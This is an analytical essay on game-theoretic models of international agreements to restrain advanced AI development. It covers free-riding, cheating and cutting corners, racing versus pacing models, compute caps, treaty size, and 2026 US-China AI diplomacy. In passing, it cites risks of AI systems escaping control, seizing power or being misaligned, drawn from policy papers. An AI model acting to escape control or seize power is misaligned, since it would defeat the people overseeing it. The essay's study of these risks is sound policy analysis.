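# Free-riding, cheating and cutting corners in international agreements on advanced AI

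## The three failures and the games behind them

International agreements on advanced AI would limit how fast or how far states and their companies develop the most capable AI systems. Nearly all are still proposals. The case for them starts from a shared disaster risk, the chance that one party's development causes a catastrophe that harms all parties. For example, a developer could lose control of a system, or a criminal group could use one to make a weapon. Given that risk, governments and companies may all prefer restraint, in which everyone develops more slowly or to a lower level than they could, to racing, in which everyone develops as fast as possible whatever the risk. But each may do better still if it goes ahead while the others hold back.

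States have no government above them to enforce an agreement of this kind, so it has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party must find it worthwhile to join and comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show whether an AI agreement could meet that test. So can history, since states have faced much the same temptation over missiles, poison gas and greenhouse gases.

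### Staying out, breaking the rules, dropping safeguards

Free-riding is benefiting from others' restraint or safety work without sharing the burden, usually by staying outside the agreement. Suppose the United States and China cap the size of the AI systems they train, and a third country with cheap electricity and large data centres declines to sign. Its companies go on building bigger systems and pick up customers, while its citizens enjoy whatever safety the cap brings. The country has broken no promise, and inspectors would be useless because it does everything in the open. It might join if the payoffs changed, for example if only members got chips or market access, or if there were a penalty for staying out.

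Cheating is joining an agreement and secretly breaking its terms. One of the two signatories might train a system larger than the agreement allows in an undeclared data centre, while its diplomats report full compliance. Because the breach is hidden, the remedy begins with verification, which is how parties check one another's compliance. It also requires a consequence that the cheating party would want to avoid.

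Cutting corners means reducing testing, security or other safeguards to develop faster, whether or not a rule forbids it. A company that keeps well under the cap plans ten weeks of safety tests for a new model, hears that a rival will release next month, and stops after four. An inspector who counts chips will find nothing wrong, and trade privileges for members won't help because the company's country is already a member. The pressure comes from competition, so remedies have to reduce what a developer gains by being early. Examples are tests that every competitor must pass before release and liability for the damage that a badly tested system does.

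The three failures can overlap. If the agreement requires the ten weeks of tests, a company that secretly skips them is both cheating and cutting corners. It is still useful to ask which of the three a proposal would stop, because even a very good inspection system does nothing about a country that never signed.

### Two powers and a cap

In the simplest agreement, two powers, A and B, promise to cap AI training. In each period, each either restrains (keeps to the cap) or races (ignores it), and neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

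| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both show restraint, each gets most of what AI has to offer, later and with less danger, for a payoff of 3. If both race, the danger cancels most of the gain and each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5, because it takes the lead and the risk comes from one reckless developer instead of two. The other gets 0, because it falls behind and still bears the risk.

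If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Signing an agreement does not change the payoffs, so two governments that sincerely agree that 3 is better than 1 still have a reason to race.

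A has two motives to race, the hope of getting 5 instead of 3 and the fear of getting 0 instead of 1. The first disappears if the shared disaster risk is so large that even a lone racer gets only 2. A then prefers to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). These are equal when p is one half, so A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain.

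The difference matters for policy because honest information about the other side's intentions can be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information makes things worse, if anything, because once A is certain that B will restrain, A knows it will get a payoff of 5 by racing.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, used both games in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) to ask when states that fear each other can still cooperate. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safe make another less safe, so both arm even though neither wants a war. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely as the gains from mutual cooperation rise, the gains from exploiting the other side fall, the harm from being exploited falls, the harm from mutual defection rises, and each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. All but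 the last of these are numbers in the table above, and an agreement can be designed to change them. Jervis gave particular weight to the harm from being exploited, because a state that could survive a betrayal can risk trusting the other side.

### Why playing again can help

The one-shot game leaves out the fact that the United States and China will still be dealing with each other next year. Suppose A and B play the same game every period, and each sees afterward what the other did. Each then adopts a conditional policy of restraining until the other races, and racing from then on.

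Let d stand for the weight, between 0 and 1, that a power puts on the next period's payoff compared with this one's. It is low if leaders are impatient, and it is also low if they think the game may soon be over. A power that keeps to the cap gets 3 in every period, worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d) in all. A power that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping to the cap is at least as good when

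3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which reduces to d ≥ 1/2.

A power that breaks the cap gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period. With d at 0.8, keeping to the cap is worth 15 and breaking it 9. With d at 0.4, keeping to it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7, so the agreement collapses although nothing about the technology has changed. Milder punishment deters cheating only if governments are more patient. Under tit-for-tat, where each side copies the other's last move, a power can race once, take its 5, accept a single period at 0 and then return to 3. It loses only 3 in the next period, so d has to be at least 2/3 to deter it.

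Permanent racing remains an equilibrium even when the game is repeated, because neither power gains by restraining alone if both expect racing for ever. But with a high enough d, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt between long-run policies. When d is 0.8, the conditional policy earns 15 against a partner who also follows it, while racing from the start earns 9. Against a power that always races, the conditional policy earns 4 and racing earns 5. Restraint is therefore the better bet if a government thinks there is more than about a one in seven chance that its rival is a conditional cooperator. When d is 0.6, that chance must be more than one in two.

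Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in "Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy" (1985), applied this reasoning to real cases in trade, finance and security. They listed four conditions that make future consequences matter more in present choices: long time horizons, stakes that recur regularly, reliable information about others' actions, and quick feedback when those actions change. They added that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows, because defectors are harder to identify and to punish without hurting everyone else.

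On AI, regular stakes look like the weak point. The arithmetic above assumes that a betrayed power can respond in the next period. Much of the debate is driven by fear of a breakout, a rapid or secret advance beyond the agreed limit, meant to gain a lead before others can respond. If one breakout could settle the contest for good, the other power could not punish it later, and the two would be back in the one-shot game. The same happens if both know which period will be the last. Nothing can deter racing in that period, so restraint in the period before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

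None of this requires the two sides to like each other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) made that point about nuclear weapons, treating arms control as a form of military cooperation between potential enemies. Washington and Moscow disagreed about nearly everything, but both wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen. The book also counted informal understandings and reciprocated self-restraint as arms control, alongside formal treaties. This broad definition is useful when looking at what Washington and Beijing did in 2026.

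### What the cap would count

The cap on training in the example needs a unit of measurement. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a huge amount of text and other data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the weights. Compute means those chips and the calculations done on them, both to train models and to run them afterwards. Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

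By a common rule of thumb, training a large language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would then take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector can also estimate training compute without seeing the model, by counting the chips and the days they run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days. A compute threshold is a limit or reporting trigger set in FLOP, and draft agreements have set it at various levels.

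The main reason to limit compute rather than the software people are actually worried about is that software is so easy to copy and hide. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that once people have downloaded a model with open weights, its developer has little power to control or withdraw it. Capabilities can also leak through a model's answers. US security agencies accused Chinese developers that month of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another's outputs; China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Advanced chips, by contrast, are physical objects that few companies can make, and a frontier model needs a great many of them, in one place or closely connected, drawing a lot of power.

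Governments already act on this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could license in November 2026 was the H200, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as second-tier. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A cap can't rely only on counting chips at the border, because companies in one country can use chips located in another.

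### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

There is no binding international limit on frontier AI development. The United States enforces limits on compute through export controls, which restrain China but do not limit American training.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping nonetheless met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and were expected to meet again in Miami in December, as The Straits Times recounted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Washington summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) carried both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for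 AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it AI and wrote "in November". A bigger gap is that neither text made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Bessent explained part of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, as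 ChinaTechNews.com noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese accounts were vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024, that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither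 government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

This may still count as arms control by Schelling and Halperin's broad standard. But it concerns how armies use AI, and a country could comply with it fully while racing to build the largest model in the world. The incident channel doesn't change the payoffs in the table either. It would be useful because the information it carries could keep a country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

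By early December the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear, and Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that the two sides still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. The firmest deadlines were domestic American ones, and none of them limits what a company may train. On 3 December the White House and six companies that had signed its AI accord set dates for outside auditors and internal controls, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

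### Why each government says it will not slow down

Washington's reason is the race with China. In June Bessent said the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for a slower pace, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In Shenzhen he also argued that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent also argues that a technological lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. This closely fits Jervis's security dilemma, since Beijing can say the same about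 American models.

Beijing's position is less clear. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) described a refusal, and noted that China's minister of state security had just published an essay on six principal risks of AI. But the foreign ministry's words on 14 September were that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao read this as a response to Amodei's framing, not a position on any particular mechanism for slowing down, and on the words alone he seems right. Amodei had paired his call with tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. The bluntest rejections of a slowdown itself came later, from advisers rather than the government. Gao Wen, a member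 of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulators should restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace.

Beijing's complaint is that Washington is offering it the 0 in the table. If China restrained itself while export controls limited its supply of chips, it would be slowed by both. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety is supposed to look like under those conditions, and nobody in Washington has answered publicly.

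Trump's sentence raises a more awkward problem. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but a government that believes the winner takes everything, and that it is winning, may prefer mutual racing. If so, there is no bargain to enforce, and better inspection will not create one. Bessent's talk of shared risks suggests that the administration does not hold that view consistently. Amodei tries to get round the problem by proposing that democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, doubts that this helps. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

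## Working out what each side gains from restraint and from racing

The payoffs in the two-power table were illustrations. Real governments would have to set them by guessing how much a lead in AI is worth and how likely a race is to end in disaster. Nobody knows either figure, and modest changes in them can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt or back.

### How much danger changes the game

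In this version, the same two powers get 5 for racing alone and 1 each for racing side by side only if nothing goes wrong. With probability q, a racer loses everything and gets 0. Racing alone is therefore worth 5(1 − q) on average, and racing side by side is worth 1 − q to each. Mutual restraint is still worth 3 to each, and a power that restrains alone still gets 0. Racing alone beats mutual restraint only when 5(1 − q) is greater than 3, that is, when q is below 40%. Above 40%, the game is a stag hunt. The last column below shows how confident A must be that B will restrain for restraint to be A's better choice.

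| Chance that racing ends in disaster | Racing alone | Both racing | Confidence A needs in B's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.9 | even certainty is not enough |
| 45% | 2.75 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 9% |

Greater danger makes restraint easier to justify, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium in every row. Even when the danger is 80%, a power whose rival is racing gets 0.2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

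The level of danger at which the game changes depends on the prize. It is 40% if the lone racer stands to win 5, but 25% if the prize is 4, 70% if it is 10, and 90% if it is 30. So a government that expects the winner to take everything can believe the risk is high and still want to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this trade-off in general terms for RAND, an American policy research organisation. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries race to AGI, and the winner ends up better off than the loser by a margin M. At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning, but a careful country whose rival accelerates wins only with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates,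 both suffer a shared loss c.

A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)M and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt. If M is 8 and x is 0.2, for example, the dividing line is c = 2.4. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c either way. Accelerating still gains (0.5 − x)M and adds no further danger, so mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is.

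Abraham and colleagues also let countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn ordinary returns from better AI in the meantime. If each country must fix its pace at the start, restraint survives a prisoner's dilemma only if careful development earns more before AGI than accelerating alone would, which seems unlikely in a market that rewards the newest model. If countries can react to each other, a threat to accelerate permanently can sustain restraint, provided that joint restraint earns more before AGI than joint acceleration and that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

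Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic. Root's one-shot game between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Competition gets worse when the game is repeated, when preemptive strikes are possible, and when an AGI breakthrough could produce "wonder weapons". Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI systems that do not act as their makers intend). The contrast with Abraham and colleagues suggests that repetition alone may not produce cooperation. What the players can do to each other between rounds presumably matters too.

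### When one side believes 10% and the other 50%

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger to be equally likely, which they list as a limit of their model. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of disaster at 10% and B puts it at 50%. A thinks racing alone is worth 4.5, so it will race whatever B does. B thinks racing alone is worth 2.5 and would restrain if A did. But if B knows what A believes, it knows that A will race. B then expects 0 from restraint and 0.5 from racing, so it races too.

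The outcome is the same as if both governments had put the risk at 10%. A's lower estimate leads both to race, even though B believes racing carries a 50% chance of ruin. If B does not know A's estimate, it may do worse by restraining in the hope that A will too, and get 0.

Both would still prefer mutual restraint, so a bargain is possible. But promises and inspections that reassure A about B's intentions won't secure it, because A would race even if it trusted B. A's own calculation has to change. A penalty of more than 1.5 for racing alone would be enough, as would evidence that raised A's estimate of the danger above 40%.

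That evidence would be hard for B to supply. Even a government that privately believed 10% would want its rival to think 50%, since it could then race alone and collect 4.5. This makes a competitor's warnings easy to dismiss, as the Global Times dismissed Amodei's. A would find evidence more convincing if its own scientists could reproduce it.

### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

A choice between racing and restraint leaves out how fast a developer goes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in response to Amodei's September call for a slower pace. They ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

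At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. It represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and institutions. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it exceeds the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as capability rises further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

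If the firms' capabilities are K₁ and K₂, firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(αK₁ − βK₂), where α > β > 0. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. When both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. The firms discount future profits at rate r, which is larger than α − β.

Suppose that both firms start level, exactly on the threshold. They could pace, which here means that both move at speed g and stay on it for ever. They run no risk, and their profits grow at g(α − β). An income that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, so joint pacing is worth

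1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race instead, profits grow at α − β, but both firms are above the threshold from the first moment. Take the simplest case, in which the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. A constant chance of losing everything works like extra discounting, so joint racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

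r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which reduces to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The two firms do better by pacing together when the hazard is at least as large as the extra profit growth they would get by moving at speed 1 instead of speed g.

The comparison so far is between two futures in which both firms do the same thing. A firm deciding alone makes a different comparison, which gives a different cutoff for joint racing.

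A firm that abandons joint pacing and races forever can never fall behind its rival, so it is sure of at least the value of joint racing. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, each firm will therefore break away and permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, but if joint pacing is worth at least as much, it can be. In this case, the cutoff for equilibrium happens to be the point at which the two payoffs are equal.

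A firm on the threshold may have a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what. If the firm slows to g, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, more than the (1 − g)(α − β) in the joint comparison, because the rival does not slow too. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, and racing remains an equilibrium for λ up to that value.

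With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. From 0.5 to 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. At a hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, joint pacing is worth 0.40 and joint racing about 0.36, but two firms that expect each other to race will keep racing. This middle region is the stag hunt again, and its width is (1 − g)β. The more a rival's progress hurts, the wider the range of hazards in which the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. This is discouraging for Washington and Beijing, which tend to see each other's gains as losses.

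Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.75. Funding safety research would then reduce the danger directly and also reduce what a firm gives up by pacing, because the safe speed is higher.

Some of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions favour racing. They count only the firms' own lost profit as harm, and a firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to pace. Other assumptions favour restraint. In the model, both firms know exactly where the threshold is, which nobody can measure in the real world. The result also depends on where the firms start. If safety is already far behind, a firm in the lead races for ever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to the hazard.

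### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capabilities immediately. Real companies may use a new AI model internally long before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

A firm that secretly speeds up now has L units of time before the rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, and since neither firm can go faster than 1, the rival cannot close the gap by racing. A race still hurts the firm that broke away, but less than before, because it starts ahead. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, joint pacing can be an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough.

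How short the lag must be depends heavily on the hazard. With the same numbers, the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained is about 0.04 time units at a hazard of 0.55, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.87 at 0.95. Pacing can be sustained with any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and not at all if it is below the lower one. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where pacing was only just worthwhile.

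A firm can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, in companies to track their unreleased models. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, studies the speed of monitoring when a firm that stops cannot start again.

### Whether slowing down alone makes anyone safer

In the pacing model, a higher hazard favours restraint. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the prospect of a bigger catastrophe will not slow it at all.

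Tan models two powers deciding whether to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both powers lose D. In a winner-takes-all contest, the power that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the power that follows expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

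The leader expects a net gain from deployment only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between this threshold and the lower one is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a power deploys although it expects to lose by it, because it expects to lose more by coming second. Suppose I is 10, π is 80% and D is 200. A power will then deploy for any prize above 12.5, although it expects a net gain only above 62.5. If D doubles to 400, the upper threshold rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

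Differences in belief can make this worse. If a power thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by a tenth of D. If D is 200, that reduction is worth 20, twice the cost of deployment, so the power would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

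In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes that standoff as a stag hunt, assuming that each side can retaliate after an attack. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting protects nobody. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument to a policy audience and concludes that mutual destruction no longer deters.

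The algebra is right, but Tan compares leading only with following, not with a future in which neither power deploys. Inside the suicide region, both powers would be better off if neither deployed. Tan acknowledges that the model omits this comparison because it starts with the race already running and treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the shared cost also drops out once one country accelerates. The two results are compatible because Abraham and colleagues ask whether to start a race, while Tan asks whether to leave one.

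Both also assume that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose that in the two-power game a disaster now reduces each power's payoff by X, and that B is racing, which brings a 10% chance of disaster. If A's racing adds nothing to that chance, A loses 0.1X on average whatever it does, so it does better by racing and gaining an extra 0.9. But if A's racing raises the chance to 20%, A expects 0.8 − 0.2X by racing and −0.1X by restraining. Restraint is then better whenever X is above 8, even though B never slows down. Two hurried programmes probably carry more risk than one, if only because there are two chances for something to go wrong. None of these papers tries to estimate how much more.

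*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. In this model, one state's caution can reduce the danger. Each state either races or pauses, whereas older models let developers choose a level of safety on a sliding scale. If control is kept, the winner gets 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of losing control, which does harm C to each side, while a win by a pausing state carries no such risk.

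The results depend mainly on C. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds. If C is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to win.

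The result is less reassuring when one state is far ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time at equal effort, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses while the other state races to overtake it. Amodei hopes an American lead would give democracies room to slow down. In this range it would, but the state behind would use the pause to catch up.

The moratorium paper has not been peer reviewed, and there are other reasons for caution. In the paper, a state that "pauses" can still win the contest, so the moratorium looks more like slow and perfectly safe development than a ban. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is mostly statements, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes in Washington have been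 rather different since then.

Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. If that share were half, neither power would gain anything by deploying first. In the example with D at 200, a share of about 44% would be enough to make each power wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. It is hard to picture either government promising that much, or the other believing the promise.

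### Whether racing is rational

The case for racing relies on a decisive first-mover advantage and a low estimate of the risk. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how a small lead could become decisive. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leading country's AI improves faster and its lead grows. That country could then interfere with its rivals' development and gain an economic and eventually a military advantage. If that advantage is worth 30 and the chance of disaster is 10%, racing alone is worth 27, compared with 3 for mutual restraint.

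Supporters of racing also argue that AGI might cure diseases and raise living standards, so delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may also need very capable systems to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing development would slow safety research as well. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could increase strategic stability.

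Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. But they argue that a race brings several dangers at once. An AI system could seize power, or the people who control it could misuse it. A rival could start a war to avoid defeat. Rapid disruption could wear down institutions until they collapse, and competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to machines.

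These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. Five independent risks of 10% each make a combined risk of about 41%, just above the level at which the two-power game became a stag hunt. But 10% is only an illustration, and the risks may not be independent. Some of them would also remain under restraint, so the decision should count only the danger that racing adds.

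The threat of war also follows from the racers' own premise that a lead is decisive, because a country that is losing would then have strong reason to stop the winner. IAPS points out that, for China, an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better than one that gave the United States a decisive advantage. China would therefore have reason to interfere whether or not it thought the American system was safe.

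Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. If the losers could catch up later, winning would be worth less, and a smaller risk would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. Their case against racing does not depend on this argument. They concede, however, that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race.

Tan's model assumes that certainty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it implausible, and they add that a country can influence its opponent through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence. A government that takes its rival's racing as given is choosing between 0 and 1 in the original table, so it will race. If it thinks its own pace affects its rival's, an outcome of 3 is possible again. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would race even if the rival stood still, so they don't need the assumption,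 and the argument with them has to be about the 5% estimate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. That view is harder to defend after Trump's remarks about winning. But the US has not publicly offered to slow down if China does, so nobody yet knows how China would respond.

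## Who has to join, and what staying outside pays

If the United States and China agreed to slow the development of advanced AI, about 190 other governments would have to decide whether to join. Most of those countries could not build a frontier model on their own, but several have enough money, electricity or engineers to weaken a limit that covers only two countries.

The two powers' restraint would be a public good, because everyone would benefit from it, including those who did nothing to provide it, and one country's benefit would not reduce another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) compares AI safety to a stable climate and the eradication of disease. A company bears the whole cost of testing a model carefully, but much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers, so companies left to themselves will probably test too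 little. Governments have the same reason to leave restraint to others.

### Ten states and a treaty of three

Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to restrain AI development. A state that restrains development loses 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state will do this alone, because it would lose 5 and gain only 2. If all ten do it, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15.

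In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked which treaties states would sign if no outside authority could enforce them. In a simple version of the theory, each state first decides whether to join, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group.

Two members would each gain 4 from the treaty and lose 5 by restraining, so a treaty between two would not require restraint. With three members, each gains 6 and nets 1, so they restrain. The seven outsiders also gain 6 and lose nothing. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1, so no member leaves. If an outsider joined, the benefit to each state would rise to 8, but the new member would net only 3, down from the 6 it had outside, so no outsider joins. The ten states net 45 in total, compared with 150 if all of them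 restrained.

In a larger treaty, a member that leaves loses 2 and saves 5, while the rest carry on. If one of the ten members of a universal treaty left, the other nine would net 13 each by carrying on without it and nothing by racing, so the tenth has no reason to believe a threat to race. The threat was easier to believe in the two-power game, where the victim of a betrayal had nothing to gain by restraining alone. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that governments can renegotiate after a defection. With three or more governments, repeating the game may no longer be enough to secure full cooperation.

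The size of the stable treaty depends on how much each state's restraint is worth to the others. The cost of restraint is 5 in every row below.

| Benefit to every state when one state restrains | Members of the stable treaty | Net gain per state if all ten restrain | Share of that gain the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1.2 | 5 | 7 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 35 | 20% |

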